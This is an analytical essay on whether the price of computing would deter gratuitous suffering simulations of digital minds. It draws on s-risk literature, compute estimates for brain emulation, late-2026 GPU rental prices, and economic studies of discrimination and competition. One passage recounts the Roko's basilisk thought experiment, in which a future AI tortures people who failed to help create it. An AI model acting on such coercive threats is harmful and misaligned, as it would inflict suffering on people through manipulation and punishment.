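# Would the cost of computing deter simulations run to cause suffering?

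## The argument and its premises

Some philosophers and AI researchers expect computers to one day run digital minds, which are programs that can have experiences, including painful ones. Whoever controls the hardware could then create such minds to hurt them for pleasure, revenge or punishment. One reason to think this will seldom happen is that computing power, or compute, is worth money, and few people would pay to make others suffer.

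Suppose the owner of a data centre can either rent the machines to customers for a million dollars a month or use them to simulate people and torment them. The owner has already paid for the buildings and processors, and the electricity bill is much the same either way, but torment still costs a million dollars a month in lost rent. Economists call this the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. An owner who chooses torment must value it above anything else that a million dollars a month would buy. If a customer rents the machines for the same purpose, the customer bears the cost instead, by outbidding everyone else who wanted them. But if nobody else would have rented the machines, the opportunity cost is zero and the tormentor pays only for power.

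Cost matters so much here because other limits on cruelty would not apply to digital victims. A human victim faints, tires and dies, and a captor has to hide them and keep them from escaping. A digital victim need not die or tire, and its owner could restart it, copy it or run it continuously. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that designers might make digital minds capable of far worse suffering than any animal's, and that private citizens own many computers and can run largely what they like on them. Laws could forbid the practice, but the post's author suspects that fully preventing it would require intensive monitoring of private machines. The cost of computing would restrain owners even without monitoring or goodwill.

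The argument assumes that a program can suffer. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumed that a computer would be conscious if it replicated the processes of a human brain in enough detail, though he acknowledged that not everyone accepts this. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, likewise describes the view that digital minds can suffer as philosophically controversial. The question of cost arises only if they can, so the rest of the discussion assumes that they can.

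### Deliberate cruelty among the s-risks

The question belongs to a small literature on s-risks, or suffering risks. DiGiovanni uses Althaus and Gloor's 2016 definition of s-risks as risks of events that would bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Before the term existed, Tomasik (2011) argued in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that a civilisation spreading through space would be more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, counts a risk as an s-risk only if the suffering would exceed all current suffering by several orders of magnitude, so even today's factory farming does not qualify.

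Baumann sorts s-risks by the mechanism that produces them. Incidental s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of efficiently pursuing some other goal, as it is in factory farming and might be in experiments on simulated minds. Agential s-risks arise when an agent wants to cause harm. Baumann's examples include sadism, hatred of an outgroup, vengeance for real or supposed wrongs, and threats between rivals in an escalating conflict. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animal suffering across many planets would be an example.

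The economic argument applies only to agential s-risks. When a profitable process also hurts someone, opportunity cost is a reason to keep it running. Baumann hopes that sadism will be quite rare, but the restraints he names are social pressure and legal protection, not price, and he thinks new technology might multiply the harm that sadistic acts do. Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would not rule out s-risks as a whole, because, as the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* stresses, catastrophic suffering could come about in many independent ways.

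### What counts as gratuitous

Gratuitous suffering is suffering that someone inflicts for its own sake, not as a means to something else. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) calls the preference behind it sadism, which it defines as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering, at least in a given context, such as when the sadist believes the victim deserves it. The definition doesn't require pleasure, so it includes someone who deeply wants an enemy to suffer, works to bring it about and then feels only that the outcome is fair.

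Scholars often define cruelty more narrowly. Statman, in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for its Own Sake*, understands it as a disposition to take delight in inflicting suffering, and equates it with what psychologists study as everyday sadism. The wider definition is better for a question about cost, because compute goes to whatever people will pay for, and someone who wants revenge but takes no joy in it may well pay more than someone looking for a thrill.

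Buhler also distinguishes sadism from spite, an intrinsic wish to frustrate what somebody else wants. A sadist cares about how the victim feels, whereas a purely spiteful person cares about whether the victim's wishes come true, and could be content to wreck a project even if its owner never finds out. In practice the two often mix, as when a meat-eater orders a second steak to enjoy a vegetarian's distress. Still, a sadist using a data centre would need it to contain a mind that suffers, while a purely spiteful agent would need only some outcome that a rival hates, which would be a torture simulation only if the rival cares about simulated people.

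To tell whether suffering is gratuitous, one can ask whether the person responsible would accept the same result, at the same price, without the suffering.

A torturer who wants a password would accept a drug that made the prisoner talk instead, so the pain is a means, even though it is deliberate. The case doesn't fit neatly into Baumann's typology, because he describes incidental suffering as suffering that nobody is actively trying to cause, and the torturer is trying to cause it. Under Buhler's definition, the torturer is not sadistic, because he has no preference for suffering as such. Real torturers may want both the information and the suffering, and Buhler points to criminal cases in which the perpetrator kept devising new torments with no other apparent purpose.

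Whether the suffering in a gladiator show is gratuitous depends on the audience. Baumann classes gladiator fights and public executions as incidental harm, because people enjoy them as violent entertainment. Buhler similarly suggests that bullfighting, though it looks sadistic, could be explained by a lack of empathy for the bull and enjoyment of an impressive spectacle. He reads public torture differently, as tribal or retributive sadism, so he and Baumann would probably disagree about some public executions. If the crowd at a simulated arena would be just as happy with fighters who only appear to suffer, the organiser has no reason to simulate real suffering, provided that unfeeling fighters are possible and cost no more to run. Bostrom finds it unclear how much cheaper such "shadow-people" would be than conscious ones, and not even obvious that anything could behave exactly like a human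 being without being conscious. If the crowd insists on real pain, its preference is sadistic and the suffering is gratuitous.

A similar distinction applies to hells built for punishment. Rulers who want only to deter crime could use a convincing fake, since their subjects need only believe in the hell. Rulers who are retributivists, meaning they hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself, would need a real one. In Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novel *Surface Detail* (2010), societies copy the minds of the dead and torment those they judge wicked in virtual hells, for what the victims experience as ages. To the extent that people run such a hell because they think its inmates deserve it, the suffering is gratuitous in the sense used here, even though they would call it justice.

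The last case is a painful training process. Baumann observes that evolution's use of pain suggests that negative reward signals might make learning more efficient, and that sufficiently complex reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial, reward and penalty, might suffer from them. A developer would switch to a painless method that trained the system equally well at the same cost, so the suffering is incidental, even if it reaches far more minds than any hell would.

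### The three premises

The economic argument appears in discussions of digital suffering mostly as an aside or a reply to someone else's worry. The numbered version below is a reconstruction from such remarks, and no single author is committed to all of it.

1. Price: the compute that a suffering simulation needs has valuable other uses, and whoever runs the simulation gives them up.
2. Competition: actors who spend compute on things that do not strengthen them lose ground to actors who spend it better.
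3. Motive: few actors value the suffering of others enough to pay the price.

Conclusion: gratuitous suffering simulations will be rare.

The premises support the conclusion in two ways. First, the premises about price and motive imply that most people who could run such a simulation will consider what they would give up and decline. Second, the premises about price and competition imply that those who go ahead anyway will control a shrinking share of the world's compute. This second argument could in principle work even if sadists were common, as long as competition were fierce enough. The first doesn't depend on competition, so it could work even in a world under a single government.

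Price and motive are also linked, because whether someone wants to cause suffering "enough to pay" depends on the price. A person who would never spend a million dollars a month to torment an enemy might spend ten cents. If compute becomes very cheap, the motive premise has to cover idle curiosity and passing anger as well as lasting hatred.

The price premise applies to pleasant simulations as much as to painful ones. Carl Shulman argued in 2012, as Knutsson (2017) reports in a reply to him, that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, so that a joule of energy could in principle produce as much of either. If so, a simulated paradise and a simulated hell of the same size and intensity cost the same to run, and expense gives no reason to expect fewer hells than paradises. Competition gives no reason either, since an actor who spends everything on bliss falls behind as surely as one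 who spends it on torment. Any reason to expect fewer hells must therefore come from what people want, so the argument depends mostly on the motive premise.

The plainest statement of the "waste" idea comes from the debate over a thought experiment. In 2010 a user of the forum LessWrong called Roko suggested that a future AI might torture people who had imagined it and failed to help bring it about. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the forum's article on the debate, commenters replied that once the AI existed, it would by default regard such torture as a waste of resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, likewise wrote in 2014 that an AI that followed through "just expends resources at no gain to itself". This argument combines the price premise with the assumption that the AI has no wish for revenge. A sadist, in Buhler's sense, would count the suffering as a gain. Yudkowsky's remark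 also concerns a threat, and whether carrying out threats is worthwhile is a separate problem with its own literature.

In explaining why advanced civilisations might not run simulations of their ancestors, Bostrom suggests that they might regard recreation as a very inefficient way of getting pleasure, since directly stimulating the brain's reward centres takes far fewer resources. This reasoning also applies to a sadist seeking a thrill, who could get it the same way without victims, but not to someone who wants the suffering to be real and cares little about how it feels to cause it. Bostrom also notes that for an activity of this kind to disappear, virtually no civilisation could contain relatively wealthy individuals who want to run the simulations and are free to do so.

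*A crux against AI sentience work for long term future*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to naming opportunity cost. It argues that people living in simulated worlds will have a strong incentive to minimize instrumental processes, to free computing resources for leisure and enjoyment. The post is about suffering in the programs that carry out those processes, and its reasoning is strong for them because nobody wants to use more computing on such work than necessary. The reasoning is weaker for cruelty, because a sadist may want to use the freed resources to torment others for enjoyment.

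*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (West 2017) comes closest to a full numbered argument. It starts from the claim that humans are generally "not evil, just lazy", so suffering should persist only where it saves people effort. The most efficient solutions to problems do not seem to involve suffering, so technical progress should move the world away from it, as West expects cultured meat to displace factory farms. The first premise assumes away deliberate suffering, so the argument covers only the incidental kind. As evidence for that premise, West notes that a fair number of shoppers pay extra for animal products they believe to be less cruel, and that he knows of no large group that goes out of its way to make farmed animals suffer more. When a commenter objected that history is full of needless sadism, such as torture for religious reasons, West answered that a desire for power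 seemed to explain the examples better than a desire for suffering as an end. That may be so, but a ruler who uses cruelty to look powerful is still willing to spend resources on it.

Other optimists single out deliberate cruelty as the hard case. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* asks what the future would look like if it were governed by one person's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what that person would want after ideal reflection. The post argues that the ideal algorithm for any purpose will not suffer, and that even if it did, a minuscule amount of concern would be enough to avoid the problem. The strongest counterargument it gives is that some people would use their resources to torture idealised versions of their enemies for ever. The efficiency argument does not answer this objection, because torture would be their purpose in using those resources.

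Opinions differ on how strong the motives for such simulations would be. Jacy Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, gives a consideration on each side. One is that technology lets people impose their intentions on the universe, and people tend to want good more than bad. The other is that many human intentions harm others, and Anthis lists endeavours in space that might do so: recreation, labour, scientific experiments, threats, revenge, justice, religion and pure sadism. The economic argument doesn't rule out labour or experiments, because they pay for themselves. It works only if revenge, justice, religion and sadism will rarely command enough compute to matter. Commenters on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also disagree about motive. One, with *Surface Detail* in mind, finds it hard to imagine who would want to inflict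 suffering on a wide scale, except powerful psychopaths motivated by a vengeful religion. Another thinks it likely that human sadists will torture uploaded people for fun, and that the total suffering could be many times worse than factory farming, because the victims can run very fast and in parallel. This second worry depends on computation being cheap, which contradicts the price premise.

None of these writers relies on competition. The reconstruction includes it because the choice route has an obvious gap. Even if few actors would choose to run such simulations, one of them might be rich. Competition is supposed to close this gap by ensuring that such an actor does not stay rich. But it would not select against suffering itself, and it would favour a painful process that turned out to be useful.

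### None, few, or little in total

"Rare" can mean several things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The conclusion might mean that no gratuitous suffering simulation will ever run. A single determined person with adequate hardware would disprove this by running one. No argument from cost could establish it, because a higher price seldom reduces the amount people buy to nothing. It would follow only if the motive premise were that no one wants such a simulation enough to pay for it, or if some authority prevented these simulations.

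The conclusion might mean that few actors will run such simulations, or that the simulations will take up a small share of all compute. The premises, if true, support this, but it is a weaker result than it sounds. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a LessWrong post that takes the opposite side from the one about Putin, guesses that around 1% of people are by nature more sadistic than empathetic when they are under no outside pressure. Most people would call 1% "few", but in a population of eight billion it is 80 million people. Even if few actors ran these simulations, they could use a large share of compute, since a single actor might own a great deal of it.

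The reading that matters most to the victims is that there will be little gratuitous suffering in total. That total is roughly the product of how much compute exists, what share of it goes to gratuitous suffering, and how much suffering each unit of compute can produce. The economic argument addresses the share. If the share fell a thousandfold while the stock of compute grew a millionfold, total suffering would still rise a thousandfold, even if the simulations became no more efficient. Commenters raised this objection within a day of West's post, arguing that the universe holds enough potential computing power for a very small fraction of people to cause an astronomical amount of suffering. Bostrom estimates that one computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power.

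How reassuring a small share of compute would be therefore depends partly on the definition of an s-risk. Baumann's threshold is absolute, several orders of magnitude above present suffering, and a sufficiently large civilisation could cross it with a share of compute too small to show up in its accounts. DiGiovanni also refers to suffering that is significant relative to the scale of the long-term future as a whole, and a tiny share would not usually meet that standard. Under the absolute standard, the risk depends on how many minds a given amount of money can keep in torment, and for how long.

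## What it costs to run a simulated mind

The number of suffering minds that someone could run for a given sum depends on how much computing each mind needs and what that computing costs. Nobody has yet run a human-like mind on a computer, so researchers have to infer its computing needs from the brain. Computing has a market price, which changes from week to week.

### How much computing a mind needs

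For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what a human brain does. His main method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's parts. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, the whole brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

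Carlsmith used other methods as checks. One takes the computing that artificial systems need to roughly imitate a part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Another starts from the brain's energy supply. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which limits how much an organ that runs on about 20 watts can process. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative, since neuroscientists have reached no consensus. They are also estimates of what would be enough, not of the minimum, and the most efficient program might work nothing like a brain and need much less.

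The newer *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for single neurons that allow a similar estimate. The simplest common model of a firing neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, which comes to between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell membrane, takes from a few hundred operations to well over a thousand, which brings the total to around 10¹⁷ operations per second. These totals are too low because they leave out the synapses, but they fall within Carlsmith's range.

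The cost of running a simulated mind depends heavily on how much biological detail a faithful copy needs, which is still unknown. If a copy had to track individual atoms, cost alone would rule out simulations run to cause suffering for a long time. Atom-level simulations usually cover less than a microsecond, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it is unrealistic at present to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect brain emulations to use much coarser models.

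Neither work estimates how much computing suffering requires. Carlsmith's figure is for matching human performance on tasks, which a program might do without feeling anything. A much smaller mind might also suffer. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single graphics processor can already simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system. If flies can suffer, and if such a simulation captured whatever makes them suffer, one chip would be enough to run a mind that suffers.

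### A year at late-2026 prices

The Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used to run AI systems, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so one chip matches Carlsmith's central figure. On 28 November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, running one human-like mind would cost $25,842 a year, or about $71 a day.

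If a mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, a hundred minds could share the chip, and each would cost about $258 a year. At 10¹⁷, one mind would need a hundred chips and cost $2.6 million a year. At 10²¹, which Carlsmith thinks the brain is unlikely to exceed, one mind would cost $26 billion a year.

Uncertainty about how much computing the brain does affects the cost estimate far more than uncertainty about chip rental prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those prices, the central estimate is $24,000 to $31,000 a year, whereas Carlsmith's range for the brain spans a factor of ten thousand. Chips also seldom reach their peak speed, and if a simulation achieved only a third of it, every cost estimate would triple.

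The money buys a year of experience, which need not take a calendar year. If the work divided neatly, ten chips could run the mind at ten times human speed and finish the year in about five weeks for the same total rent. Someone with a slow computer could run the same mind at a tenth of human speed. The victim wouldn't notice the difference unless it could see a clock outside the simulation.

### Memory and the cost of the first mind

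These sums assume that the chip can hold the mind, but a brain emulation is too big for it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Even at one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100,000 gigabytes, which would fill 1,250 H100s. Carlsmith assumed adequate memory and fast enough connections, and he warns that his figures therefore can't be used to determine which actual computers would be sufficient. He mentions a large brain simulation run by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing all its synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich didn't have, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Storing that much data would take 125,000 H100s, which would cost about $3.2 billion a year to rent.

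For simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power. Andregg (2023), in a talk at a brain emulation workshop, also called connectivity a significant challenge, but suggested that the task may be easier than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough. Renters also currently appear to pay more for memory. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has about three-quarters more memory and faster access to it. EconoTimes put the H200's rent at $6.88 on the day the H100 rented for $2.95.

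The need for memory raises the minimum outlay more than it raises the cost of each year of experience. Renting the 1,250 chips in the example would cost $32 million a year, far more than a hobbyist could afford. But together the chips could perform over a thousand times the 10¹⁵ operations per second that one mind is assumed to need. Their operator could use the surplus to run the mind faster, or to run many copies that share one stored set of connections. If data could move between the chips quickly enough, the cost per year of experience would fall back towards $26,000. Copies that learned would gradually need separate storage, which limits the saving, and slow links between the chips may limit it further. Cheaper kinds of memory exist, but they are slower.

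The running cost also excludes the cost of creating a digital mind. Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per reconstructed neuron for the first complete map, of a millimetre-long worm, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, although better software may well lower that. One AI system reportedly sped up proofreading, the most laborious step, 84-fold.

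Training an artificial mind from scratch is also expensive. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about a billion times as many operations to train as it uses to classify one picture. This cost deters only whoever makes the first mind. Once a usable file exists, a tormentor who bought, copied or stole it would pay only the marginal cost of one more run. The price premise has to rest on that smaller figure, because most people who might run a suffering simulation would not have built the mind themselves.

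### Rent, forgone profit and electricity

An outsider pays the market rent to use a machine, and an owner who uses it while a customer is waiting gives up that same rent. Other people face very different costs for the same hour on the same machine.

A company that is short of compute may lose more than the rent. If an AI company were turning customers away and could earn $6, after its other expenses, from each additional H100 hour, an employee who used an H100 to torment a digital mind would cost it $6 an hour, or about $52,600 a year if the mind ran continuously. The loss can stay this high only while the company can't rent more machines at $2.95 an hour, because otherwise it would rent them and serve the customers too.

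At the other extreme, the simulation runs on a machine that would otherwise have stood idle, so the only extra cost is electricity. An H100, with its cooling and its share of the server, draws roughly a kilowatt. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs $876, about a thirtieth of the rent. The extra cost is slightly lower than that, because idle machines also draw some power.

| Operations per second | H100s needed | Rent at $2.95 an hour | Forgone profit at $6 an hour (hypothetical) | Electricity at 10 cents an hour |
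|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1/100 | $258 | $526 | $9 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $25,842 | $52,560 | $876 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $2.6 million | $5.3 million | $87,600 |

*Cost of one year of experience for one human-like mind, ignoring memory limits.*

The premise is therefore much stronger for some owners than for others, and it matters how much of the world's compute is scarce and how much is spare. In late 2026, there is evidence of both scarce and spare compute.

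One sign of scarcity is that renting an H100 for a year costs about as much as buying one, which the research organisation Epoch AI priced at $26,000 in 2025. The rent also has to cover the server, building and power, but buyers of computer hardware don't usually expect a design that went on sale in 2022 to earn so much four years later. Contracts for whole data centres also suggest scarcity. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that customers pay about $40 million per megawatt of capacity a year on contracts lasting three to six months, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Customers who want machines at once, without a long commitment, therefore pay roughly two to four times as much.

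Under these contracts, what a company pays for compute can differ from what it gives up by wasting it. A company that secured a low five-year price still gives up the high short-term price if it runs torture simulations on machines it could sublet for a few months. The low price of long contracts also suggests that companies and their suppliers expect rents to fall.

By the end of November some of that easing had begun. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX, which rents out computing from its data centres, had cut its rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described AI start-ups that had committed to more servers than they could use. Such a start-up owes the rent whether or not it uses the servers, but using a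 spare hour still has an opportunity cost if someone else would rent it, and at $11 an hour plenty of customers evidently still would. A glut like this lowers the opportunity cost but leaves it far above the price of electricity.

Opportunity cost falls to almost nothing only where reselling computing time isn't worth the trouble, as in the gaps between jobs at a data centre or on a computer at home. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a table that updates every five minutes, listed an H100 from about 16 cents an hour and an RTX 4090, a graphics card made for video games, from about 6 cents. These prices weren't typical, but they indicate how little some owners will accept. An RTX 4090 working hard uses about 4 or 5 cents of electricity an hour, so an owner who could rent it out for 6 cents gives up only a cent or two by using it for something else.

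A gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. That would be enough to run one human-like mind at the low end of Carlsmith's range, or a mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations per second at a tenth of human speed. If anything protects digital minds from the owners of gaming computers, it is the card's limited memory, which could not hold an emulated human brain, though a mind with a more compact design might fit.

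### What falling prices do

Computing has been getting cheaper for decades. In an earlier study of graphics processors, Epoch AI found that the number of operations per second that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. Its later study of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 found a faster rise of about 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. These figures use purchase prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets, so rental prices could change at a different rate.

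If rents followed the recent trend, the cost of a given simulation would fall tenfold in just under six years and a thousandfold in about 17, or about 25 at the older pace. After a thousandfold fall, a mind that costs $25,842 a year to run today would cost $26, and ten cents would buy about 34 hours of its experience instead of two minutes. Many more people would pay to hurt someone at that price only if the demand for harm were sensitive to price.

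Software may cut costs faster than hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of using leading language models to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Chips that improve by 50% a year can explain only a small part of that drop. Digital minds designed from scratch might benefit from similar savings. An emulated brain offers less room for them, because it must reproduce the brain's own internal processes in some detail to count as an emulation.

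Cheaper computing also attracts new uses, which compete with cruel simulations for the same machines. Spending on the chips in Epoch AI's trend rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. By the end of that period, a dollar bought about two and a half times as much performance, so buyers were acquiring about 40 times as much computing power each quarter.

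Demand like this keeps even old chips in use. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* challenges the usual accounting assumption that each new generation of Nvidia chips makes the last one obsolete. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own or rented hardware, and Ornn found that the cheapest suitable one completes a task for roughly a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Owners of older chips can earn money by running these models, so using the chips for torment would still mean giving up that income.

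New uses for computing can hold up the price of an operation only while supply lags behind demand. If manufacturers can keep making chips at a falling cost per operation, competition will pull the price down towards that cost, however valuable the best uses are. Drinking water is worth more to people than almost anything else they buy, yet it is cheap because suppliers can easily provide more of it. Someone who wants to run one more simulation will pay the market price, which may be far below what buyers with the most valuable uses would have paid. The price would stay high only if something that chips require ran short, such as electricity, factory capacity or, in the very long run, energy and matter.

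Bostrom's 2003 calculation gives an idea of what might be possible in the very long run. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (His figures multiply to about 15 times as much at both ends of the range.) At Carlsmith's central estimate and today's rent for an H100, simulating that history would cost around $10¹⁷, roughly a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. Bostrom's planet-sized computer, performing 10⁴² operations per second, would finish in at most 15 millionths of a second, even with the multiplication corrected.

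A civilisation that had used up its spare matter and energy might value every operation highly. But whoever controlled one such computer could use those 15 microseconds to simulate all of human history, or to torment as many simulated people for as many years. How much losing that time would matter to a very rich actor depends on what else the actor wants.

### Cost per unit of suffering

All these figures are for the cost of running a mind, and minds that cost the same may not suffer equally. The owner of a digital mind that costs $26,000 a year would pay the same amount whether it was mildly bored or in agony.

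Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, the 2012 post that Knutsson answered, is about hardware designed only for feeling. Shulman's default expectation, "by symmetry", is that the maximum pleasure such hardware could produce per joule equals the maximum pain. He thinks the symmetry seems to hold when judged by the choices that agents make between pleasures and pains, or by the number of neurons or their equivalents involved. He also argues that designers could create beings that experience more pleasure and more pain than any human can.

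Evolution shaped brains for survival and reproduction, so most of their activity goes to seeing, moving, remembering and keeping the body alive. Hardware built only to produce pain could leave much of this out. If Shulman is right, the lowest possible price of suffering could be far below the price of a human-like mind.

Knutsson accepts that such beings are possible but doubts that the comparison between H and D has a clear meaning. He imagines comparing fear with pride, in units called fearons and pridons. Nobody could say whether a joule produces more fearons or pridons without knowing what counts as one of each, and he thinks the same problem applies to pleasure and pain.

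One proposal for measuring suffering is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a feeling that a subject can detect. Knutsson objects that a machine built to produce as many of these as possible might not seem to anyone to be suffering especially badly. He also asks Shulman to explain how existing data on the choices of humans and other animals could support a claim about hardware that nobody has built.

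Even if someone settled on a unit, equal totals could still differ in intensity, according to Knutsson. Hardware for producing pain might concentrate its units in a few extreme experiences or spread them over many mild ones, and the worst pain could be much more intense than the best pleasure even if H and D were equal. In a 2022 essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding gives a reason to expect such a difference. If people mostly act to relieve needs and desires, there may be no pleasure beyond complete contentment, while pain would have no matching limit. Some Epicurean philosophers likewise held that the absence of pain is the upper limit of pleasure.

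Knutsson's other objection is that Shulman compares what the finished hardware would produce but leaves out the cost of designing it and writing its software. Machines for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to create than machines for producing pleasure. If so, a simulated hell could cost less than an equally large paradise once development is counted, even if both used the same amount of electricity. Knutsson gives no evidence for this, and the reverse is also possible.

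Nobody yet knows how much it would cost to simulate a given amount of suffering, and the cost also depends on the tormentor's motive. Someone who wants a particular enemy to suffer has to pay to run a mind that is recognisably that enemy's, including the memories and personality. Someone who wants as much suffering as possible can use whatever kind of mind produces it most cheaply.

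## Whether competition eliminates costly cruelty

A billionaire could easily pay most of the prices in the last section. According to the competition premise, a billionaire who did so would still fall behind rivals who spend their money better. Since the 1950s, economists have debated a similar claim about employers who discriminate by race or sex, and they have been able to test it.

### Employers who pay to discriminate

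In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker treats prejudice as a taste that people pay to satisfy. In a later encyclopedia article, *Discrimination, Economic*, he measures a prejudice by how much income a person will give up for it. He adds that a hatred can't be very strong if the person is reluctant to give up any resources to satisfy it.

Suppose men and women do a certain job equally well, but so many employers avoid hiring women that women earn $45,000 a year and men $50,000. An employer who insists on a hundred men pays an extra $500,000 a year. A rival who hires a hundred women can use that money to cut prices or expand. If competition is strong enough, the prejudiced employer must eventually hire women or close, and the expanding rivals bid women's wages up towards men's. From this reasoning, Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that if any firms did not discriminate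 at all, only those firms would survive (quoted in Pager 2016, *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*). If the competition premise is right, an owner who spends the $500,000 on suffering simulations must also eventually stop or close.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) explained how a market could select efficient firms even if nobody running them knew what efficiency required. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. Loss-making firms disappear in the same way, whatever their owners intended.

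But Alchian stressed that a firm can survive without maximizing its profits. It only has to make some profit and do better than its actual competitors. A cruel owner could therefore survive by being good at everything else, or because the competitors waste just as much on bad management. Luck also keeps some firms going. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

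Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, built a model in which firms that maximise profits die out. Each firm's earnings vary randomly, and it fails when its capital runs out. An owner who wants the largest total payout, and values money more the sooner it comes, keeps a limited reserve in the firm and withdraws everything above it. Sooner or later a run of losses wipes out the reserve. If an owner steadily withdraws less than the firm earns on average, the reserve grows and the firm may never fail. If new firms behave in varied enough ways, practically all the long-run survivors in the model are firms that did not maximise profits.

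The steady owner could spend the withdrawals on anything, including cruelty, because survival in this model depends only on how much the owner takes out. But the owner has to attract investors at the start, and only a profit maximiser can do that if investors can get the highest possible return elsewhere.

### What happened when competition increased

Until the 1970s, only twelve US states let banks open branches anywhere in the state. Banks protected from new competitors earned more than they could have in an open market, and they could share the surplus with favoured employees. States lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years, so economists could compare bank employees' wages before and after deregulation, using other industries and states that had not yet deregulated to account for general trends.

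*The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after deregulation and women's by only 3%, so the surplus from regulation had apparently gone mainly to men. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999), an earlier account of the same research, reports that women's share of managerial jobs rose by about 4 percentage points.

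Black also describes her study with Elizabeth Brainerd of US manufacturing from 1977 to 1994. They compared the effects of growing imports on concentrated industries, in which four firms made at least 40% of sales, and on industries that were already competitive. For every 10-point rise in the import share, the part of the gender wage gap that education, age and race could not explain fell by about 6.6% in the concentrated industries, relative to the competitive ones. This effect could account for about a quarter of the fall in the gap over the period. Trade as a whole still lowered women's relative wages, perhaps because imports hurt low-skilled workers most, and the decline in discrimination only partly offset this.

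*Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America* (Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov, 2014) was a stronger test of Becker's theory. Deregulation improved banking, which made it easier to start companies of every kind and so increased competition well beyond the banks. If prejudice was holding down Black workers' wages, new competition should have raised them most where prejudice was strongest. Levine and his co-authors ranked the states by prejudice, which they measured by how far the number of interracial marriages in the 1970 census fell below the number predicted from the population's age, education and racial mix.

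In the more prejudiced half of the states, Black men's wages rose by about 7.5 percentage points relative to those of comparable white men within five years of deregulation, closing about a third of the initial 21-point gap. In the less prejudiced half, new companies also formed, but relative wages barely changed. A general rise in low-paid workers' wages would not explain this difference, and Black workers gained at every wage level. Most of the gap remained after five years, though some of it may reflect differences in skill that the data don't capture.

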